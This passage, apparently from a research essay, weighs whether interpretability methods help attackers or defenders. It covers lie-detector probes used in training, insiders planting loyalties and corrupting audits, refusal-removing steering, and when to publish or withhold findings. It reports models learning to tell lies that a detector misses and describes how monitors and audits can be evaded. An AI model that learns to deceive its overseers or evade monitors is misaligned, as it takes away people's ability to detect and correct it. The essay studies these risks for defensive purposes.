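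Other researchers have similar plans. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites early successes in using attention patterns and middle-layer activations to improve the training of reasoning models. Another survey, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), describes a move from explaining models to editing, steering and eventually designing them. It adds that models designed to be transparent usually do worse than ordinary ones on large, complex tasks, so developers have little reason to adopt such designs yet. The published gains are modest, but a company might not publish a larger one.

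Capabilities research can also help interpretability. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) revisited InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer had almost no neurons that researchers could interpret. Engineers had since changed the design of such networks to help the deeper layers learn. In a network with these changes but the same size and training data, Cammarata found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. Early checks of a 32-billion-parameter language model suggested that roughly 90% of its neurons' signals served one main purpose.

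If that holds for the largest models, some of the progress developers make will help defenders interpret those models. But the claim is controversial. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works.

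The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in this work during OpenAI's talks with Goodfire. His interest isn't evidence of a capability gain, since OpenAI also had security breaches to explain.

### Training against a detector

A developer can also make a good detector unreliable by accident. Suppose a company uses a lie-detecting probe in training and lowers the model's score whenever the probe raises an alarm. Because training reinforces high-scoring behavior, a model that tries many answers may become honest, or it may drift toward lies that the probe misses, even if it has no information about the probe. If the probe reads the activations of the model being trained, training can also change those activations so that the model keeps lying without setting off the probe.

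Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied this with Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters. They assumed that the people judging the answers would prefer a lie unless the detector exposed it. A truthful answer was worth 1, an undetected lie 2, and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share s of lies, a lie chosen at random is worth on average

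2(1 − s) − s = 2 − 3s

This is more than 1 only if s is below one third. If models lied at random, a detector that catches 70% of lies would therefore be good enough, because the average lie would be worth −0.1. But when models could try out their own answers during training, over 85% of their answers were deceptive once the detection rate fell below roughly 70–75%. They had learned to choose lies that the detector missed, and each of those is worth 2 however many other lies it catches.

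With a detector that caught 95% of lies, only 8% of a model's answers were deceptive. Models also stayed mostly honest if training kept them close to an honest starting model. Another training method, which used fixed pairs of answers instead of the model's own attempts, kept deception under 25% at realistic detection rates. In one model that lied 93% of the time, the detector still scored many of the lies as more suspicious than true answers, so a stricter threshold would have caught them but raised more false alarms.

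A careless developer may be tempted to use a lie detector that isn't good enough. The detector caught around 68% of lies at a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, and around 91% at 1%. A company that wants fewer false alarms would therefore move toward the detection rates at which models learned to deceive. It is unclear how this applies to the largest models. Lie detectors tend to work better on larger models, but Cundy and Gleave expect those models to need fewer examples to learn to evade detection.

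Prasad and colleagues also trained a model on probe scores, but it did not learn to evade the probes. The probes gave nearly the same results on the trained model's activations as on the original's. As a precaution, the researchers had computed the training scores from an unchanged copy of the model. But Cundy and Gleave's detector also used an unchanged copy, and their models evaded it by wording their lies differently. The incentives may explain more of the difference. Cundy and Gleave's setup rewarded a successful lie more than the truth, while nothing in Prasad and colleagues' setup favored false claims over good corrections.

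Some safety researchers call training on a model's internals "the most forbidden technique". Nanda defended research on it in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). All training rewards some imperfect measure of good behavior, and he saw no basic reason to rule out measures taken from inside a model. Training usually produces whatever behavior is easiest to learn, so fooling the probe only has to be harder than learning the desired behavior. He was more worried about developers repeatedly retraining the probe as the model changes, because that could produce a model that no probe can read.

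Nanda's critics wanted to keep interpretability as a test that the model has never trained on. If a company trains a model on a detector and the alarms stop, the model may have improved or learned to hide the problem, and the company needs a detector kept out of training to tell which. One critic expected companies to adopt any method that seemed to fix a problem, unless someone had already shown that it led to concealment. Nanda answered that if one kind of probe breaks, other tools may still work, and that nobody has yet made interpretability reliable enough to be an important part of an audit. He wanted experiments to settle how much damage such training does. The evidence so far seems to support keeping at least one monitor out of training, as Cundy and Gleave also recommend.

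A company that uses a probe as a reward may therefore lose the ability to detect that its model is misaligned. Steering during training, such as adding a vector for a bad trait and removing it afterwards, doesn't reward the model for passing a detector. It may therefore do less damage to the company's detectors, though Nanda counts it among the methods whose side effects still need study. If it does less damage, a developer worried about a misaligned model has reason to prefer some write-side methods to careless use of read-side ones.

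### When the attacker works for the company

An employee who wants to plant a hidden loyalty in a model doesn't need interpretability, because poisoning the training data can be enough. Neglecting research on steering would therefore do little to stop this person. The company's main problem is that it doesn't know anything is wrong. Once it finds out, it can cancel the release, go back to an earlier version or train the model again. Editing the model might be quicker. Barez and colleagues describe how an edit could remove a backdoor that reveals a password, but the defender in their example already knows the trigger.

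Detection is therefore worth more against insiders than any method of changing the model. It also shows some promise. In 2024, Anthropic researchers used activations to detect backdoored behavior in models that ordinary safety tests had failed to expose. A loyalty that needs no trigger is probably harder to find. If it influences the model in many ordinary situations, the activations that a company records as normal will already include its effects.

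The insider may also help to run the detectors. Someone who chooses the trusted inputs, sets the threshold or writes the audit report can make a compromised model look clean, however good the method is. Suppose a company runs three audits, each with an independent 50% chance of finding a planted loyalty, and there is a 20% chance that the insider controls the system that all three depend on. The chance that at least one audit succeeds is

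0.8 × (1 − 0.5³) = 70%

If three separate teams run the audits on separate systems, and the insider has an independent 20% chance of controlling each one, every audit has a 40% chance of success and the total is

1 − 0.6³ = 78.4%

Improving all three audits from 50% to 60% while they still share a system would raise the total only to about 75%, and no improvement could raise it above 80%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a funder worried about insiders should spend some of the money on separating the people who build models from those who audit them. Verification has an advantage here because anyone with the weights can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it, but nobody can yet prove anything so complicated about a large model.

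### Four adversaries compared

Anomaly detection's ranking changes least across adversaries because it gives almost no help to any of them. The other methods' rankings depend much more on the attacker.

| Method | Person misusing a model | Developer racing ahead | Insider planting a loyalty | Misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Slightly favors defenders: a published proof is safe, but proofs don't yet cover requests for harmful help | Roughly neutral: proofs work only on tiny models, though explanations that shorten them could also suggest better designs | Potentially the best defense: outsiders can check a proof without trusting the company's staff | Favors defenders in theory: a model can't fool a valid proof, but nobody can write "never deceives" as a formula |
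| Anomaly detection | Favors defenders of hosted models, but people who download a model can turn it off | Nearly neutral: a record of normal activations suggests few ways to build stronger models | Favors defenders if the insider can't choose the trusted inputs | Favors defenders if the model was honest on the trusted inputs, but not if it had a hidden aim throughout training |
| Enumerative auditing | Mixed: a public list shows companies what to monitor and attackers what to avoid | The riskiest read-side method: a complete account of a model could show how to improve it | Favors defenders, who can search without knowing the trigger, unless the insider practices on the same tools | Favors defenders if they keep the results out of training and remember that the list is incomplete |
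| Steering | Favors attackers with open-weight models, although they can also fine-tune | Small gain: prompting and fine-tuning usually give better control | Slightly favors defenders: it can help auditors expose hidden behavior, while an insider needs a change that lasts | Favors defenders: it can suppress a model's awareness of being tested |
| Editing | Favors attackers: one person can remove refusals permanently and share the result | Small gain: it can correct a fact without retraining | Favors attackers: a precise edit may pass ordinary tests, while defenders must find the problem before they can remove it | Little help so far: a model may still have another way to produce the behavior after an edit |

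## How can publication choices shift the balance?

Funders influence which research happens, but researchers decide how to share the results. They can publish everything, publish only part, delay publication, or tell only a few people. Their choice affects which adversaries learn about a finding and how soon.

### Who gains from a publication?

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back the larger versions because it worried that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It released them in stages and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure. The term comes from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program usually warns its maker first and the public later. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile. One of them pointed out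 that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before making them public.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned AI researchers against relying on this comparison. They examined what determines whether publishing a result helps attackers or defenders more. How much it helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication therefore makes the most difference to those in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it themselves. Who falls in this zone depends on what researchers release, since an insight mainly helps experts who were already close to it, while code helps people who couldn't have written it. This fits the history of altered models, whose numbers jumped when somebody released a program for removing refusals,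 not when the paper behind it appeared.

Defenders also need a fix that works and reaches everyone at risk. This is easiest with software, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and many computers install it automatically. Locks are much harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, one building at a time, and locksmiths accused the researcher of being irresponsible. Publishing nuclear engineering research helps defenders even less, since knowing how a centrifuge is designed doesn't help anyone build better shelters.

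Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse was often harder to fix than a software bug, because it tends to exploit social habits that nobody can change quickly, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They didn't consider the other benefits of open science, so their conclusion doesn't settle whether to publish. Their examples also mostly involved fake text and voices. Many interpretability findings concern a flaw in a particular model, which seems more like a software bug, but only if somebody can patch the model.

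### When nobody can patch the model

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. After an update in April 2025, GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored an earlier version. OpenAI can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

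Suppose researchers find that switching off a few neurons in a downloadable model makes it help with cyberattacks. The developer can train a corrected version, and companies that host the model can install it, but attackers will keep the old one. If the researchers wait three months before publishing, the developer will have time to correct its next model, but the copies already downloaded will remain just as vulnerable.

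This seems to count against publishing at all, but attackers may not gain much either. Casper and colleagues note that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the neurons may only give attackers a quicker way to do something they could already do. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends asking whether information merely documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. It suggests that public reports can include overall results, broad types of attack and sanitized examples. Here, the researchers could report how often the safeguard fails without listing the neurons.

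Warning the developer first also makes sense only if the developer is a defender. If the finding makes training cheaper, the adversary is a developer racing ahead, and a warning gives that developer the result before anyone else.

### How widely to circulate a result

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan order publication options by how many people they reach. The narrowest option is to send a private document to a few trusted people. The next is to post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, which they think have the highest share of readers who care about alignment of any public venue. Preprints reach more people, and conference papers reach the most. Hobbhahn and Chan recommend that researchers at first share work only privately if it has a high potential to increase capabilities, and publish it widely if that potential is low.

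Work can spread further than its place on the scale implies. A post can go viral, as Nanda's work on grokking did, and nobody can take back a result once it is public. Keeping work private also has drawbacks, because researchers lose outside feedback and newcomers never see the work. More importantly, the scheme sorts readers by whether they care about alignment, which makes sense if the worry is that developers will build more powerful models. It does little about misuse, because someone who wants to remove a model's safeguards can also read LessWrong.

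The researchers Hobbhahn and Chan consulted disagreed about how much secrecy the field needs. Organizations had few ways to exchange sensitive results safely, and Bushnaq suggested starting with honor-based confidentiality agreements so that a system would exist before anyone urgently needed it. Stephen Casper, who later led the work on open-weight models, thought it was often better to avoid work that is too risky to publish, because other people may misuse or copy it. Casper wanted anyone who does take on risky work to have no stake in the profits. Nanda also cared more about the choice of project than about secrecy, and was "pretty opposed to secrecy or paralysis". He did suggest checking before publication whether the result would directly help a capabilities researcher without improving anyone's understanding of models.

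Choosing projects carefully can't replace a publication policy, because researchers don't know in advance what they will find. Arditi and colleagues could hardly have been sure beforehand that a single direction would control so much of a model's refusal behavior.

Publishing an interpretability result helps the field catch up with capabilities research if it saves each field the same total amount of work, but not if it saves every researcher the same amount of time. Some commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan's post argued that openness should help interpretability catch up because far fewer people work on it. Suppose there are 100 interpretability researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers. If a result saves each field ten years of one person's work, interpretability gains 10% of a year's effort and capabilities gains 0.1%. But if it saves every researcher a week, both fields gain about 2%.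 A tool that each field would otherwise have to build once is closer to the first kind of saving, while a general insight into how models learn is closer to the second. This supports Hobbhahn and Chan's view that foundational insights are the riskiest to publish.

Another commenter, who teaches at the University of Melbourne, wanted to recruit academics because they will publish something anyway, and it might as well be interpretability. James Payor worried about where the field's prestige would come from, since capabilities researchers will give the most credit to whatever helps them. Somebody asked whether researchers should publish a tool that could explain an entire network. One defender of openness found this case unclear, because the main reason to publish is to speed up interpretability, and such a tool would leave little to speed up. The argument for openness may therefore weaken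 as the field gets closer to succeeding.

### One finding, released in five ways

Suppose a team studies a popular open-weight model and finds a direction that tracks whether the model represents a user as a likely fraudster. A detector based on this direction catches requests that text filters miss. Subtracting the direction makes the model help with fraud without making it worse at anything else.

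All the numbers here are invented. Companies that host the model need two months to put the detector into service, and if all of them use it, it prevents 5 units of harm a month. Attackers who have the steering vector do *a* units of harm a month beyond what they could do by fine-tuning. If the team tells nobody, another team will publish the same finding after 12 months. The team has five options:

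- **Full release.** Everyone gets the detector and the vector immediately.
- **Delayed release.** The developer, which serves 60% of the model's users, gets a warning three months before everyone else.
- **Detector only.** The team publishes the detector but not the vector. Attackers now know what to look for and find the vector themselves after four months.
- **Hosted access.** The detector stays on the team's server, which scores any text that people submit. Companies with 40% of the users are willing to send it their customers' conversations. Attackers find the vector after eight months.
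- **Private sharing.** Only the developer and a few trusted researchers learn anything.

| Option | Harm prevented in 12 months | Months attackers have the vector | Net benefit if a = 0.5 | Net benefit if a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 50 | 12 | 44 | 14 |
| Delayed release | 44 | 9 | 39.5 | 17 |
| Detector only | 50 | 8 | 46 | 26 |
| Hosted access | 20 | 4 | 18 | 8 |
| Private sharing | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

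If the vector gives attackers little that fine-tuning doesn't, secrecy does more harm than it prevents, and even full release works well. Delaying the release is better than releasing everything immediately only if *a* is above 2, because the delay makes the other companies wait three months longer for the detector. Private sharing is the best option if *a* is above 2.5, but it leaves the smaller companies that host the model, and their customers, without protection until somebody else publishes.

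The detector-only result depends on the kind of detector. If it is a linear probe whose direction also works for steering, attackers don't have to wait four months, and releasing only the detector is no better than full release. The team could instead publish a detector that isn't built on a direction for fraud. It might also have to withhold the training examples, since an attacker could use them to calculate a vector, but that would make the detector harder for others to check or improve.

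Hosted access does badly in this example because many companies don't want to share their customers' conversations. It does let outside researchers test the detector without a copy, but attackers can test it too, by rewording a request until the score falls. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026) describes this risk for a tool that tests how deep a model's refusals of dangerous biology requests go. People must sign an attestation to get the tool's most sensitive material. If anyone uses the tool to find a feature that can disable refusals, *BioRefusalAudit* recommends telling the developer before publishing.

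Shovelain and McKernon compare private sharing to keeping smallpox samples in a few very secure laboratories in case scientists need them. They call the analogy imperfect, and one reason is that a research finding is harder to contain than a virus sample, because anyone who downloads the same model can look for the same direction.

If another team would publish after three months instead of 12, all five options would have a net benefit between −4 and 5 when *a* is 3, so the choice would matter much less. AI agents that do research could shorten the wait. But Shevlane and Dafoe don't think researchers should assume that others will publish, because if everyone reasons like this, everyone publishes. They recommend asking, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If no researchers published the finding and attackers working alone needed three years to make it, private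 sharing would beat the detector-only option by 28 units instead of 4. One team can't create that situation by itself, so this is a better argument for shared rules than for a single team's secrecy.

### Is a secret detector stronger, or just untested?

An attacker who has a copy of a detector can practice against it. Shevlane and Dafoe describe an experiment with Grover, a model built to write fake news. When researchers filtered out the articles that a detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of the new articles. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason not to make detectors freely available. Hobbhahn and Chan similarly want to keep some safety tests "in reserve", because developers might train their models to pass any published test for deception.

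Secrecy alone doesn't prevent trial and error. Suppose a company's detector catches 90% of requests for help with fraud, and an attacker has 20 versions of a request, each with an independent chance of getting through. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

If the detector is public, the attacker can find the successful version at home and send only that one. If it is secret, the attacker has to experiment on the company's own service. A company that closes an account after three alarms reduces the attacker's chance to

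1 − 0.9³ = 27%

Secrecy helps because it forces attackers to experiment where the company can see them. It helps less if they can easily open new accounts, and not at all if they have downloaded the model.

A secret detector may also be worse because fewer people have looked for its faults. If it catches only 70% of requests, an attacker with one account has a 66% chance of getting a request past it. If a public detector catches 95%, an attacker who tries 20 versions of a request has a 64% chance. In this example, public testing would have to raise the detection rate from 70% to about 95% to offset the advantage that publication gives the attacker.

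Companies can get some of the benefits of testing without publishing. Barez and colleagues suggest that developers test a system before deployment against adversaries who have full knowledge of its safeguards. Hired testers could do this under a confidentiality agreement. The results would show whether the detector still works well without secrecy, which would then be an extra layer of protection, or whether the company was relying mostly on secrecy.

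If a company keeps a detector secret, outsiders have to take its word for the results. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four levels of disclosure that could reduce this problem, and the company could use both the second and the third. At the second level, researchers share weights, prompts or test records with vetted outsiders who can repeat the work. At the third, they announce that they are withholding something and explain why, then release it once the risk has fallen or defenses exist.

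Secrecy is least useful against adversaries inside the company. An insider may already know how the detector works. A model can also learn during training to evade a detector it has no information about, as Cundy and Gleave's models did.

### What researchers released in 2025 and 2026

Most prominent releases were open. In October 2026, Anthropic described the J++ lens, an improved version of its Jacobian lens that Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey developed through its fellowship program. The Jacobian lens translates activations in a model's middle layers into words for the concepts they represent. It averages calculations from many positions in a text, some of which add a lot of noise. The J++ lens groups similar activations, fits each group separately, and gives little weight to groups that produce poor readings. In Anthropic's tests, it revealed intermediate steps in a model's reasoning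 more reliably than the original. Anthropic released the code, ready-made lenses and an online demonstration.

The original lens had already spread quickly. Within days of its launch, Neuronpedia added support for ten more models, and it offered ready-made lenses for 36, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The website also let visitors swap one concept for another inside a model and see how the answer changed, so it gave people a way to change models as well as read them.

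Alibaba was just as open with Qwen-Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders that it released in April 2026. For one 30-billion-parameter model, Alibaba provides 131,072 features at each of 48 layers, about 6.3 million in total, and lists steering among their uses. In a notice, it prohibits using the tools to interfere with a model's capabilities for non-scientific purposes or to produce harmful content. Violators lose their license and face legal liability, but Alibaba would have trouble enforcing this against an anonymous person with a private computer.

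Goodfire is the clearest case of withholding. In *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire* (December 2024), McGrath explained that the company had removed features related to dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behavior from its hosted service, Ember. It also filtered what users typed and what the models wrote. Safety researchers could ask for access to the removed features, so Goodfire was combining hosted access with private sharing. Goodfire removed about 30% of the features for Llama 3.1 8B but only 3.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. It seems unlikely that harmful concepts made up so much more of the smaller model, so the difference may come mostly from how the company trained or filtered the two dictionaries.

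These restrictions soon became less important. Eighteen days later, Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* released downloadable autoencoders for both models. The company directed people to Ember for the feature labels, but Neuronpedia later published automatically generated labels for the larger model. These labels made the filtered features much easier to find if the download included them. If it didn't, someone could train a new autoencoder, which takes more work but no secret knowledge. Other researchers were also publishing the kind of material that Goodfire had filtered. *Safe-SAIL* (2025) released 1,758 features related to pornography, politics, violence and terror, with explanations of what they represent.

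Researchers can also treat withholding as a substitute for helping defenders. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers about AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Half withheld code or prompts, and half published both. In each group of 27, only four papers disclosed vulnerabilities, controlled access or gave defenders specific advice. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest a more useful approach, in which researchers put extra work into defensive tools and release them more widely than their other work.

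In a November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues support openness with some exceptions. They want researchers to consider the harm that a detailed analysis of safety-critical behavior could do, and to withhold it when the risk is high enough. Researchers who find a failure in a deployed model should work with its developer to fix it before releasing the details. But they don't want to restrict the field itself, because openness also lets other people check results and discover failures that would otherwise stay hidden. These positions are compatible because a researcher can withhold a particular vector or list of neurons and still publish the method and the main result.

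The survey doesn't specify when withholding is warranted, but Shevlane and Dafoe's factors suggest that the case for it is strongest when a developer can fix the flaw, attackers have no easy alternative, and nobody else is likely to find the flaw soon. A jailbreak of a hosted model that depends on an obscure internal mechanism might qualify. A new way to remove refusals from a small open-weight model probably wouldn't, because attackers can already fine-tune the model, and publishing at least warns the companies that host it.
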